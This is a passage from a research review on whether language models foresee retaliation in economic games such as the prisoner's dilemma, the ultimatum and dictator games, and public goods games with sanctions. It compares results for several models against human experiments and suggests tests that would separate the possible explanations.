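Claude used Forgiver at every value of x below 10. It punished defection the same way whether that punishment was ample or nearly worthless, which suggests a fixed habit. GPT-5, by contrast, cooperated less often after mutual defection as x rose, from 49 trials at x = 1 to 24 at x = 6. With a 1% chance of the game ending, this kept defection unprofitable up to x = 6, but at x = 7 and above its punishments were too mild. GPT-4o and Gemini also forgave less as x rose, and GPT-4o had almost stopped forgiving by x = 2.

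### Punishing a defection and expecting to be punished

Four of the models always defected after being exploited, and Llama usually did. A model can learn that response from any description of tit-for-tat and can follow it by checking only the previous round. Expecting punishment is harder, because the model must predict how its partner will respond.

The best evidence that some models anticipate punishment comes from a version of the prompt that described a single round with no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each opened the repeated game with cooperation in all 50 trials, but never cooperated in the single round. Gemini's count fell from 41 to 8. Neither reaction to the other player's earlier moves nor a fixed disposition to cooperate can explain these drops. Llama cooperated 50 times in both versions.

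Games of known length complicate this result. Pal and colleagues had each model play one game of exactly ten rounds against every other model and one against a copy of itself. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all its games. The other four models cooperated in every round. Claude and GPT-4o had never cooperated in the single-round version, yet they cooperated in round ten, when nobody could retaliate. They may have learned to cooperate in repeated games and done so without checking whether any rounds remained. Only GPT-5 behaved in both tests as a model that anticipates punishment would.

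Small changes in tone also had large effects. The original prompt already defined the reward as the total number of points. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" cut opening cooperation to zero for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, but left it at 50 out of 50 for GPT-5 and Llama. The payoffs and the partner's ability to retaliate were unchanged, so a model that cooperated to avoid losing points had no reason to switch, unless it took the sentence as a hint about its partner. An instruction to get more points than the other agent does change the goal, and GPT-5 opened with cooperation only once when given it.

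Forgiver can help show whether a model is applying a learned lesson or predicting punishment. Suppose the prompt tells the model that its partner follows Forgiver and that the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round. A model that applies the usual lesson about partners who retaliate should cooperate, but one that weighs the actual punishment should defect, because constant defection is the better strategy by the calculation above.

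### How much neutral wording hides

Nie and colleagues describe their untrained model's success on classic games as "semantic lookup", in which the name of the game retrieves a memorised move. A neutrally worded prompt leaves out the name, so it cannot directly trigger this kind of recognition. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) also uses neutral wording. But the prompt in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) names the prisoner's dilemma and states that the equilibrium is for both players to defect, which the paper acknowledges as a confound.

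A model can still recognise the game from its payoffs. The values 5, 3, 1 and 0 come from Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, which are among the most widely discussed experiments on cooperation. The payoff experiment avoids these numbers but keeps their order, and that order defines a prisoner's dilemma. L was also always the cooperative move and always came first. A preference for L cannot explain the answers of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5, which never chose it in the single-round game, but it might explain why Llama always did. Swapping the letters would show whether it does. Multiplying every payoff by the same number would test whether models are recalling the original numbers, because the best moves would stay the same.

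Recognition is less of a concern for models that can solve unfamiliar games. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) covers a complete set of game types, not only the famous ones. GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model, chose the move that game theory prescribes nearly every time, and its accuracy fell only slightly as the games became more complex (a correlation of −0.18). The accuracy of models without reasoning training fell about as much as people's did (around −0.4). However, solving a single-round game does not require predicting retaliation, so this result is evidence of only some of the abilities needed to anticipate punishment.

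### A proof that reasoning agents reach an equilibrium

Pal and colleagues measured strategies at a fixed moment. In March 2026, Kang proved that if agents keep learning about each other, then under certain assumptions their play approaches a Nash equilibrium without any special training.

The proof concerns what Kang calls "reasonably reasoning" agents. Such an agent starts with probabilities for the strategies its opponent might follow and updates them by Bayes' rule after each round. Its starting probabilities must not rule out anything that will happen, and its own plan must eventually come arbitrarily close to the best reply to its beliefs.

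Language models produce answers by random sampling, so Kang does not require an exact best reply in every round. The agent can draw one hypothesis about its opponent, in proportion to its beliefs, and play the best reply to it. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the expected loss is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. If the agent gives one strategy 90% probability and another 10%, the expected loss is at most 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. At 99% certainty, the limit is about 0.02.

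If all the agents meet these conditions, their play will eventually follow, as closely as desired, the path of an approximate equilibrium of the rest of the game. The theorem does not specify how long this will take or which equilibrium they will reach, and permanent mutual defection is one possibility.

The theorem also requires accurate beliefs only about events that occur. Two players who would never retaliate might each be convinced that the other follows grim trigger. Both would then cooperate forever out of fear of a punishment that does not exist. Nothing would contradict their beliefs, and their moves would be those of an equilibrium. The theorem therefore cannot show that players have correctly predicted how their partner would respond to defection.

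Kang adds a stronger condition for agents that draw a single hypothesis about the opponent's strategy. The agent chooses from a short list that includes the true strategy, and its observations must eventually rule out every strategy on the list that would lead to different payoffs. As long as both players keep cooperating, the agent cannot tell a retaliator from a player who always cooperates, so a list containing both could fail this condition. Kang claims only that a restricted list meets the condition, and notes that the list used in the simulations may be broader.

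*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 mini's moves in repeated games with the best replies to its stated beliefs about the opponent. Those replies would have raised its expected payoff in 8.5% of trials with two options per player and in 28.1% with three. The assumption that models reply well to their own beliefs therefore looks reasonable for simple games but weaker for slightly more complex ones.

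Kang paired copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five games, with 20 runs of at least 200 rounds each. One version of the model chose its move directly. Another predicted the partner's next move and then replied to it. In the third, the model picked the partner's likely strategy from a list, and a program simulated the possible replies and played the best one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, all three versions scored 100% on a measure that counted both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as equilibrium play. Kang then described a cooperative strategy in the prompt and told the model to expect its partner to follow it. Under that strategy, a player who is exploited responds by defecting for three rounds. With Kang's payoffs, a defector gains 2 points immediately but loses at least 3 in each of those rounds, so defecting is unprofitable. The version with the simulator followed the cooperative path in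 99.5% of the final rounds, and the other two never did. When the models had to learn the payoffs from noisy results, the rates were 73% with the simulator, 15% with a prediction of the next move and 0% with neither.

In the version with the simulator, the model contributed only a guess about its partner's strategy. In the version where Qwen simply chose a move, Kang switched off its usual reasoning, so its failure there does not show what it would have done if it could reason for itself.

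## Offers made when the other side can reject them

Predicting how a partner will retaliate over many rounds takes a lot of planning, but a model that cannot do it may still foresee a single, immediate punishment. The ultimatum game isolates this simpler case. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both receive the suggested shares; otherwise, both receive nothing.

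Proposers offer 40% of the sum on average, according to a review of 37 papers that Affonso uses as a benchmark. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, note that responders often reject offers below 20% of the sum, which costs them money but costs the proposer more. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

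When two players meet only once, the proposer has no earlier rejection to react to, so a high offer cannot be reactive adjustment, but it can still be generosity. Economists measure generosity with the dictator game, in which the proposer makes the same division but the receiver cannot reject it. People give about 28% on average in that game, according to an earlier review cited in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). How much more a proposer offers when the receiver can reject the offer measures how much it gives to avoid rejection. For people the difference is about 12 percentage points, although the averages for the two games come from different groups of subjects.

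### What a selfish proposer should offer

The table uses invented chances that the responder accepts each offer when 10 dollars is being divided. The proposer's expected earnings are the amount it would keep multiplied by the chance of acceptance.

| Offer | Amount kept | Chance of acceptance | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $9 | 20% | $1.80 |
| $2 | $8 | 50% | $4.00 |
| $3 | $7 | 80% | $5.60 |
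| $4 | $6 | 95% | $5.70 |
| $5 | $5 | 99% | $4.95 |

A selfish proposer who expects a low offer to be rejected offers 4 dollars. The same proposer gives nothing in the dictator game, where the other side can't reject the offer, so the whole 4 dollars is offered to avoid rejection.

A generous proposer might give 4 dollars in both games. The comparison then can't show whether the proposer has foresight, because generosity alone explains the offer, and a proposer who already gives enough to avoid rejection has no reason to give more. With these chances, an even split earns the proposer 75 cents less than an offer of 4 dollars, so a proposer who chooses it is either following a norm of fairness or expecting a more demanding responder.

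### Ten models in both games

Few studies report both offers for the same model. Affonso ran both games but reports only the ultimatum offers, which were 40 to 50% for Anthropic's models. Offers of that size look cautious, but without the matching dictator figures they could equally be generous. (The underlying data are public, so other researchers could make the comparison.)

Polachek and colleagues tested ten models as proposers between February 2025 and January 2026. The stakes were hypothetical and ranged from 20 to 200,000 rupees (roughly $0.24 to $2,400). Most models answered about 300 times at each stake in each game. The table shows the average share offered across the five stakes. The paper's main text refers to two of the models as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but its appendix identifies them as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the table uses the appendix's names.

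| Model | Dictator game | Ultimatum game | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.3% | 18.8% | +15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 37.4% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5 | 34.1% | 45.3% | +11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.1% | 24.9% | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 3.7% | +3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.0% | 36.7% | −4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.8% | 1.5% | −5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% | 34.7% | −11.5 |
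| GPT-4 | 48.8% | 22.5% | −26.3 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 34.6% | 5.1% | −29.5 |

Five models offered more when the responder could reject the offer. A fixed level of generosity cannot explain the increase, and obedience explains it poorly because the instructions in both games recommended giving as little as possible. Polachek and colleagues adapted these instructions from a 2011 experiment in Northeast India that was designed to elicit low offers. The villagers in that experiment offered only 19% on average in the ultimatum game. They did not play the dictator game, so nobody knows how large the human difference would be with this wording.

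DeepSeek-R1's increase is the least informative of the five. The model nearly always gave nothing as a dictator, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee. That is the offer the ultimatum instructions recommended, since they explained that a responder who wants money should accept anything above zero.

The averages also hide large differences between stakes.

| Stake in rupees | GPT-5, dictator | GPT-5, ultimatum | Gemini 2.5 Pro, dictator | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ultimatum |
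|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45.7% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 44.8% |
| 200 | 38.5% | 44.3% | 22.7% | 34.6% |
| 2,000 | 12.7% | 42.6% | 24.8% | 36.6% |
| 20,000 | 26.7% | 41.8% | 13.1% | 36.9% |
| 200,000 | 46.8% | 48.2% | 16.8% | 34.0% |

GPT-5 offered between 42% and 50% in the ultimatum game and between 13% and 47% in the dictator game, where the receiver cannot reject the offer. It gave almost half in the dictator game at the lowest and highest stakes, so the risk of rejection explains little of its ultimatum offers at those stakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro offered at least 10 percentage points more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game at every stake, which is more consistent with anticipating rejection.

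### Models that offered less under threat

Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five models failed to distinguish between games with and without retaliation. GPT-4 did distinguish them, but it offered less than half as much in the ultimatum game, whereas a proposer worried about rejection would offer more. The instructions for the ultimatum game may have caused this, because they contained a longer argument for low offers. That argument amounts to the textbook solution of the game, and GPT-4 may have followed it or recognised its conclusion.

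Gemini 1.5 Pro shows the clearest lack of foresight. At 200,000 rupees its average ultimatum offer rounded to zero, so a responder would have lost practically nothing by rejecting it. It was also the only model whose offers fell steadily as the stakes rose. The villagers' offers fell too, from 24% at 20 rupees to 12% at 20,000, but this made strategic sense because responders became less willing to reject a low share of a large sum. Gemini 1.5 Pro had almost no room for a similar cut because its offers started at 6%.

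The large number of answers makes these results look more certain than they are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered 40% in all 300 ultimatum answers at 200 rupees and gave 50% in all 300 dictator answers. Repeating a prompt shows how consistently a model answers it, but not whether a slightly different prompt would produce the same difference between the two games.

Small changes in wording had large effects. All the prompts began by telling the model to respond as if it were human. When Polachek and colleagues repeated that sentence at the end of the ultimatum prompt, offers rose by about 30 points for Kimi K1.5 and 21 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Those increases are at least as large as the difference between each model's offers in the two games. No dictator prompt repeated the sentence, so the games cannot be compared under the new wording. Telling GPT-4 that it already owned 493 rupees lowered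 its offers by about 15 points, whereas prior earnings had no significant effect on the villagers' offers.

An older model, text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3.5), advised players to give less when the other player could reject the offer, whereas people usually give more. In *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024) asked the model how much of 10 euros a player should send. Across about 30,000 answers per game, it suggested 4.13 euros on average in the ultimatum game and 6.44 in the dictator game, where the other player cannot reject. The ultimatum figure is close to what people offer, so it would look prudent without the dictator figure for comparison.

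### Reasoning about the responder

In the experiment by Polachek and colleagues, only DeepSeek-R1 produced a chain of thought before its answer. The paper prints two examples from the ultimatum game with 20 rupees at stake. In one, the model starts with the theoretical offer of 1 rupee, cites the finding that people often reject offers below 20%, calculates that it would lose the other 19 rupees if rejected, and settles on 5. If the text reflects how the model reached its answer, this is anticipated punishment. The model went beyond pattern-matching by applying a published finding to its own possible loss.

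The other example is less convincing because the model switches between 1 rupee and larger offers as it tries to work out whether the user wants the textbook answer or a human one. It also ends with an offer of 5 rupees. Neither example is typical, since the model's average offer at that stake was about 1.3 rupees.

In repeated ultimatum games, proposers may also be reacting to earlier responses. Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, had copies of GPT-4 divide 100 dollars in each of five rounds, with 100 games for each pairing of personalities. Proposers described in the prompt as selfish offered about 30 dollars on average, and those described as concerned with fairness offered about 40. The next offer fell by 1 to 4 dollars after an acceptance and rose by 4 to 8 dollars after a rejection. The averages therefore combine what GPT-4 anticipated with what it learned from the responder,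 and only the opening offers, made before any response, could separate the two.

If models overlook the responder's likely reaction, telling them to think about it should change their offers. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tested such prompts. Six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, played 2,700 games of splitting 10 dollars, and the prompts assigned the players greedy, fair or selfless personalities. A rejection led to another round, and the players lost the money only if they had not agreed after five rounds. An early rejection therefore punished the proposer much less than in the standard game.

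Some prompts told the proposer to predict the responder's beliefs, desires and intentions before making an offer. Yadav and colleagues measured how far each opening offer was from what they would expect of a person with the assigned personality, such as an even split from a fair one. Offers were about 16 cents closer to that standard with these prompts than with prompts to reason step by step. Offers made with no instruction to reason were also 14 cents closer than the step-by-step ones, so telling proposers to think about the responder brought offers only about 2 cents closer than giving no instruction to reason. In a second analysis that allowed for similarities between games, most effects of the reasoning prompts disappeared.

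The personality in the prompt mattered far more. Fair proposers opened with an offer they labelled fair in 848 of 900 games. Greedy proposers ended up keeping 60 to 64% on average, less than the 70% or more that Yadav and colleagues expected. Yadav and colleagues suggest that training for cooperation kept the models from demanding more, but the models would also keep less if they conceded to avoid rejection or after being rejected. The experiment did not include a dictator game, so its results cannot separate these explanations.

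### Even splits without fear of rejection

An even split is often the socially approved offer, whether or not the other side can reject it. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes it as the social norm in the dictator game, and says people give because breaking that norm is psychologically uncomfortable. A model trained on human writing and human approval could reproduce the norm in both the dictator game, where the other side can't reject the offer, and the ultimatum game, where it can. GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave 49% and 46% as dictators, which is consistent with this explanation.

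*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) suggests that models may respond so consistently to unfair offers because their training data covers the ultimatum game widely. The literature on the game also reports that people offer about 40% of the money in it and less in the dictator game. A model that learned this from its training data could reproduce the difference without considering what it would lose if its offer were rejected.

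A variant called the impunity game would help separate these explanations. The responder can still reject an offer, but only the responder then loses its share. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) used the game to test models as responders, but testing them as proposers would be more revealing. The prompt would still describe offers and rejections, so a model that associates those words with 40% should continue to offer 40%. A model that gives more only to protect its own earnings should lower its offer to what it gives in the dictator game.

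Another approach is to have the responder reject an even split. Suppose the prompt describes the responder as a program that accepts 6 dollars or more out of 10 and rejects anything less. A model that follows the fairness norm would offer 5 dollars and earn nothing, while one that foresees the rejection would offer 6 and keep 4. If the program's minimum were 2 dollars instead, a selfish model with foresight should offer 2.

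Zhang and colleagues found direct evidence that generosity affects ultimatum offers. They measured how the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that gave 46.4% in the dictator game, differed when a prompt called it generous rather than selfish. They then used that difference to adjust the model's activity while it answered neutral prompts. Shifting the activity in the generous direction raised its offers in both the dictator and ultimatum games, and shifting it the other way lowered them. The same adjustment barely affected its answers to three numerical puzzles, so it did not just make the model produce larger numbers.

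The adjustment also raised the smallest offer that Llama would accept as a responder. If Llama predicts other players' behaviour from its own standards, the adjustment may have led it to predict more rejections when it was the proposer. Its higher ultimatum offers could then reflect that prediction as well as greater generosity.

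## Choosing between a group that can punish and one that cannot

A proposer in the ultimatum game always faces a responder who can reject the offer. In other settings, an agent can choose whether to join a group that can punish it. If the agent foresees punishment, this should affect both which group it joins and how it behaves there.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a public goods game. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. In every round, each agent first joined either a sanctioning group, whose members could reward and punish one another, or a sanction-free group, whose members could not. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's common pool.

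The prompts gave the agents no goal. They showed each agent its own choices, results and written reasons from the last five rounds, along with what the other agents had done and earned. The experimenters shuffled the agents' labels every round so that no agent could retaliate against a particular agent later. They ran the games between January and March 2025, five times for most models but only once for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, to save money.

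### The cost of free-riding in one round

The experimenters multiplied each group's pool by 1.6 and shared it equally among that group's members. Every agent then received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend on each other. One token bought either a reward of 1 token or a deduction of 3. An agent's payoff for the round was

(20 − c) + 1.6 × C/n + 20 − s + r − 3p

where c is its own contribution, C is the total contributed by the n members of its group, s is what it spent on rewards and punishments, and r and p are the reward and punishment tokens it received. In the sanction-free group, s, r and p are always zero.

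Suppose all seven agents join the sanctioning group, six contribute 20 tokens and one contributes nothing. The pool of 120 grows to 192 and is split equally, so each agent gets 27.4. The contributors now have 47.4 tokens and the free-rider has 67.4. If the free-rider had also contributed, everyone would have had 52, so it gained 15.4 by free-riding. If each of the others spends one token on punishing it, it loses 18 and ends with 49.4, less than it would have earned by contributing. With five punishment tokens it would have lost only 15, and free-riding would still have been slightly profitable. If we ignore rewards, a selfish agent with foresight should therefore contribute to this group if it expects at least six punishment tokens.

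A reward moves a token from one agent to another, so rewards don't change the group's total. Each token used for punishment lowers that total by four, because the punisher loses one token and the target loses three.

### Contributions and sanctions by model

In the table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The first four models do not have reasoning training and the others do.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Free-rode | Punishments per reward |
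|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.88 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (high) | 12.57 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.07 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini (low) | 9.28 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

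The models without reasoning training contributed more and never free-rode. But all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the difference may partly reflect how one company trained its models in 2024 and early 2025.

The human benchmark comes from an experiment in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007), in which 84 people played 30 rounds. At first 37% chose the sanctioning group, but 93% did in the last round. They contributed 18.3 tokens on average in the sanctioning group and 2.9 in the other. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare the 18.3 tokens with the models' averages across both groups, which is fair only for models such as Llama that almost always chose the sanctioning group.

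People used 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas every model used more rewards than punishments. Agents that write their own rules can also be reluctant to punish. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), one group of agents agreed, after deliberating, on a minimum contribution of 1% of each player's wealth, but nobody enforced it. By contrast, an automated search for good rules produced a rule that told agents to punish low contributors.

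The ratio can be low even when agents punish each other. Rewards cancel out across a group, so without punishment, Llama's agents would have averaged 40 + 0.6 × 18.71 = 51.2 tokens per round, but they averaged 46.8. Each punishment token destroys four tokens, so the missing 4.4 tokens amount to about one punishment token per agent per round. The same calculation for GPT-4o leaves less than 0.2 tokens missing, so its agents hardly punished.

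If the ratio counts tokens, Llama's agents also gave each other about 17 reward tokens apiece per round. An agent that stopped contributing might have lost all of these, slightly more than the 15.4 tokens it stood to gain. The prospect of rewards could therefore have sustained Llama's contributions even if the agents did not anticipate punishment. People seem to respond differently. In Gürerk's data, subjects contributed more after being punished, but rewards had no significant effect, and cooperation declined over time in a version with only rewards.

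### Free-riding where nobody can punish

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues do not report contributions separately for the two groups, even in their appendices, but we can partly infer them from other figures. o1-mini chose the sanction-free group 72.0% of the time and free-rode 69.3% of the time. The rates were 52.4% and 51.4% for o1-preview, and both were 29.5% for o3-mini at its high setting. The simplest explanation is that these models free-rode almost only in the group where nobody could punish them. If they contributed nothing there, they must have averaged 18 to 19 tokens in the sanctioning group, about as much as Llama.

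o1-mini's rates of free-riding and of choosing the sanction-free group also stayed within 3 percentage points of each other in six further runs in which the experimenters changed its payoffs. Free-riding was slightly more common than choosing the sanction-free group in all six, so at least some of it took place in the sanctioning group. Other models did not follow this pattern. GPT-4o mini chose the sanction-free group 41% of the time but never free-rode, and o3-mini at its low setting chose that group 57% of the time but free-rode only 7% of the time.

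Another run weakens the case that o1-mini was responding to the threat alone. The experimenters kept the rules but described the game as a community project, with an "Independent" group and an "Accountable" one. o1-mini still chose the group without sanctions 71% of the time, but free-rode only 46% of the time. So in at least a quarter of its choices, it joined the group without sanctions and contributed more than 5 tokens. The original prompt had called the game a public goods game, whose textbook solution is to contribute nothing. Some of o1-mini's free-riding may have come from recognising the name.

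### When agents choose their own group

Even a complete table of contributions by group would not show that the threat of punishment changed anyone's behaviour. If four agents always contribute 20 tokens, three always contribute nothing, and only the generous ones join the sanctioning group, average contributions will be 20 in that group and zero in the other, even though the threat had not changed what any agent contributed. Using copies of a single model does not solve this problem, because an agent can decide in the same line of reasoning to cooperate and to join the sanctioning group.

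However, the choice of group can itself be a sign of foresight. An agent that plans to free-ride and therefore joins the group that cannot punish it has taken punishment into account. The paper's appendix follows the reasoning of one o1-mini agent that learned to avoid the sanctioning group only in reaction to being punished. It joined that group in round one and contributed 10 tokens, and the other members punished it so heavily that it reported a payoff of about −10.7 for the round. It then left, and in round three it gave this loss as its reason for staying away.

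Gürerk's data are more informative because they show how individuals' contributions changed when they switched groups. Of the people who moved into the sanctioning group, 80% contributed more than they had in the previous round, and 27% went from contributing nothing to contributing everything. Of those who moved out, 71% contributed less. Fixed differences in generosity between people cannot explain these changes. But the subjects chose when to move, and most had already seen reports of punishments by then.

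People make their first-round contributions before anyone has been punished. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories.

| Range of laboratory averages | Sanctioning group | Sanction-free group |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in the first round | 7.4 to 11.2 | 5.8 to 7.3 |
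| Contribution in the last round | 10.7 to 19.8 | 1.3 to 3.4 |

Most of the gap in contributions developed during play, when people could see what happened to free-riders. Even the small gap in the first round could exist because cooperative people chose the sanctioning group. It would be valuable to make the same two comparisons for language models, looking at agents that switch groups and at first-round contributions.

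Generosity explains Llama's contributions at least as plausibly as deterrence does. When the experimenters cut the deduction per punishment token from 3 tokens to 1, a full group needed 16 punishment tokens rather than six to make free-riding unprofitable, yet Llama's average contribution barely changed, at 18.8 tokens. This is only weak evidence against deterrence, because it comes from a single run and six angry members could still have spent 16 tokens between them. Llama also cooperated at least 99.5% of the time in the standard public goods game in *The Memory Curse*, although that prompt urged it to think about the long run.

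Experimenters can stop agents from sorting themselves into groups by imposing a punishment stage on everyone. Doing so did not raise contributions in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*.

### What the agents wrote about punishment

The most direct evidence that o1-mini took punishment into account is its explanation for free-riding. In round two, after moving to the sanction-free group, the agent wrote that there was "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation". It added that others were unlikely to contribute more without the threat or incentive of sanctions, so the best contribution was zero.

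This explanation ties the agent's decision to the absence of sanctions, but the agent gave it one round after being punished. The explanation also concerns the effect of sanctions on other agents more than on the agent itself, and the agent does not say that it would have contributed if others could punish it. Contributing nothing is also the standard textbook answer for a group without sanctions.

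The appendix also includes first-round reasoning from one agent each of o1-mini, Llama and o3-mini at its medium setting. All three joined the sanctioning group, explaining that sanctions would encourage other members to contribute. Each then contributed 10 tokens as a compromise between its own interest and the group's. None of the quoted explanations mentions the risk of being punished for giving too little, though o1-mini was soon punished for doing so.

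In round seven, the o3-mini agent came closer to anticipating punishment. Every member had contributed 10 tokens in every round, and the agent chose to contribute 10 again because this minimised "any risk of triggering sanctions or rewards". It had no recent punishment to react to. But an agent weighing its payoffs would have no reason to avoid rewards, so it may have preferred not to stand out.

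Such remarks were fairly uncommon. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the agents' explanations into 15 overlapping categories, including one for avoiding retaliation or punishment. They report the results by type of behaviour rather than by model. For the cooperative type, which consists of the four models without reasoning training, the table compares the retaliation or punishment category with arguments about fostering cooperation.

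| Decision | Avoiding retaliation or punishment | Fostering cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Which group to join | 6.1% | 83.1% |
| How much to contribute | 13.5% | 91.5% |
| Whom to reward or punish | 30.8% | 85.3% |

Concern about retaliation was highest when these agents were deciding how to treat others, which may help explain why they preferred rewards. This category does not distinguish punishments an agent anticipated from those it had already received.

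For the defecting type, exemplified by o1-mini, the paper reports a rate of 7.4% for the choice of group. Its figure of 26.8% for contributions cannot be correct, because it exceeds the 6.3% reported for the whole family of risk-related reasons that includes this category. The same 26.8% also appears for two other types of behaviour.

### Willingness to punish and expectation of punishment

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning from five developers. In its public goods game, four players each chose whether to keep 100 points or contribute them to a pool that was doubled and shared. In two other games, the model could give up 6 points to take 30 from someone. In one, the model had given points to a partner who, choosing at the same time, had given none. In the other, a stranger had taken points from a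 third player. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model contributed or punished, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Models | Contributed | Punished the partner | Punished the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96, 20 | 13, 4 | 98, 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100, 2 | 100, 74 | 100, 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23, 0 | 90, 79 | 95, 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99, 93 | 92, 74 | 97, 100 |
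| Qwen3-30B, without and with extended thinking | 64, 0 | 96, 57 | 100, 59 |

The reasoning version contributed less in all five pairs, though only slightly less for Claude. The results for punishment were mixed, although Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning reduces it too. All five reasoning versions punished the partner less often, but DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking punished the stranger slightly more often. These two models also demanded higher offers as responders in the ultimatum game.

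Nobody could punish in the public goods game, and a selfish player who understood the rules would keep everything, so the drop in contributions does not show that reasoning models are worse at foreseeing punishment. If anything, a model that contributes nothing without a threat is a better subject for testing deterrence, because any contributions it makes under threat are less likely to come from generosity.

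Reasoning does not always make models uncooperative. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), where models lost nothing by helping others, o3 expressed an intention to defect in 39% of its private thoughts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, never did. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, which are newer than any model in the two 2025 experiments. These models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with extortionate ones. This shows that they respond to how a partner plays, but they may be reacting to its earlier moves.

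Players are deterred by punishment when they predict how others will respond, and this does not depend on whether they would give up their own earnings to punish someone. A selfish player with perfect foresight would never do so to punish a stranger it will not meet again, but it would contribute whenever the threatened punishment was large enough. Another player might punish every free-rider out of habit and still fail to foresee that others would punish it.

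The results from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fit this distinction. At its high setting, o3-mini had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards and free-rode in almost 30% of its choices, while GPT-4o hardly punished and never free-rode.

A model's willingness to punish can still affect whether it expects to be punished. If it treats punishment as a waste of points, it may predict that its partners do too and won't carry out their threats. That prediction might well be right when the partners are copies of the same model.

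Li and Shirado's prompts always cast the model as the possible punisher, so they do not test whether the threat of punishment would deter it. Reversing the roles in the game with the partner would test this if the deduction were also raised from 30 points to 60. Withholding the gift saves a player 50 points, so with a maximum loss of 30, a selfish player should withhold it even if punishment is certain. With a deduction of 60, a selfish player should give if it thinks the chance of punishment is above five in six, and should give nothing when the punishment stage is removed. Comparing a model's choices in this role with its choices as the punisher would show whether it expects others to act as it does.

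## A punishment stage added to a public goods game

Researchers can keep agents from sorting themselves into groups by running the same public goods game with and without a punishment stage that applies to everyone. In each round of the punishment version, players see what the others contributed and can then pay to take tokens away from them.

### The effect on people

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) ran the version that many later experiments copy. They put 112 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round. Every group member received 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. The students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%, and the punisher paid 1 token to assign one point, rising to 30 tokens for ten points.

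| Group membership | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same members in every round | 3.2 | 18.2 | +15.0 |
| New members in every round | 1.9 | 12.3 | +10.4 |

The average difference across all the students is about 12 tokens. Punishment was severe enough to make free-riding a bad choice. In the fixed groups, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points. A player who contributed nothing while the other three gave 20 would earn 44 tokens, compared with 32 for also giving 20, but 6.8 punishment points would reduce the 44 to about 14.

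The timing of the increase is the best evidence that people anticipated punishment. In sessions that began without punishment, contributions jumped in the first round after the experimenters introduced it, before anyone had lost any tokens. All six fixed groups that played in this order gave more in that round than in the first round of the whole session, which suggests that a fresh start alone did not cause the jump. The instructions referred only to "points" and a "project", so the students were not responding to the word "punishment".

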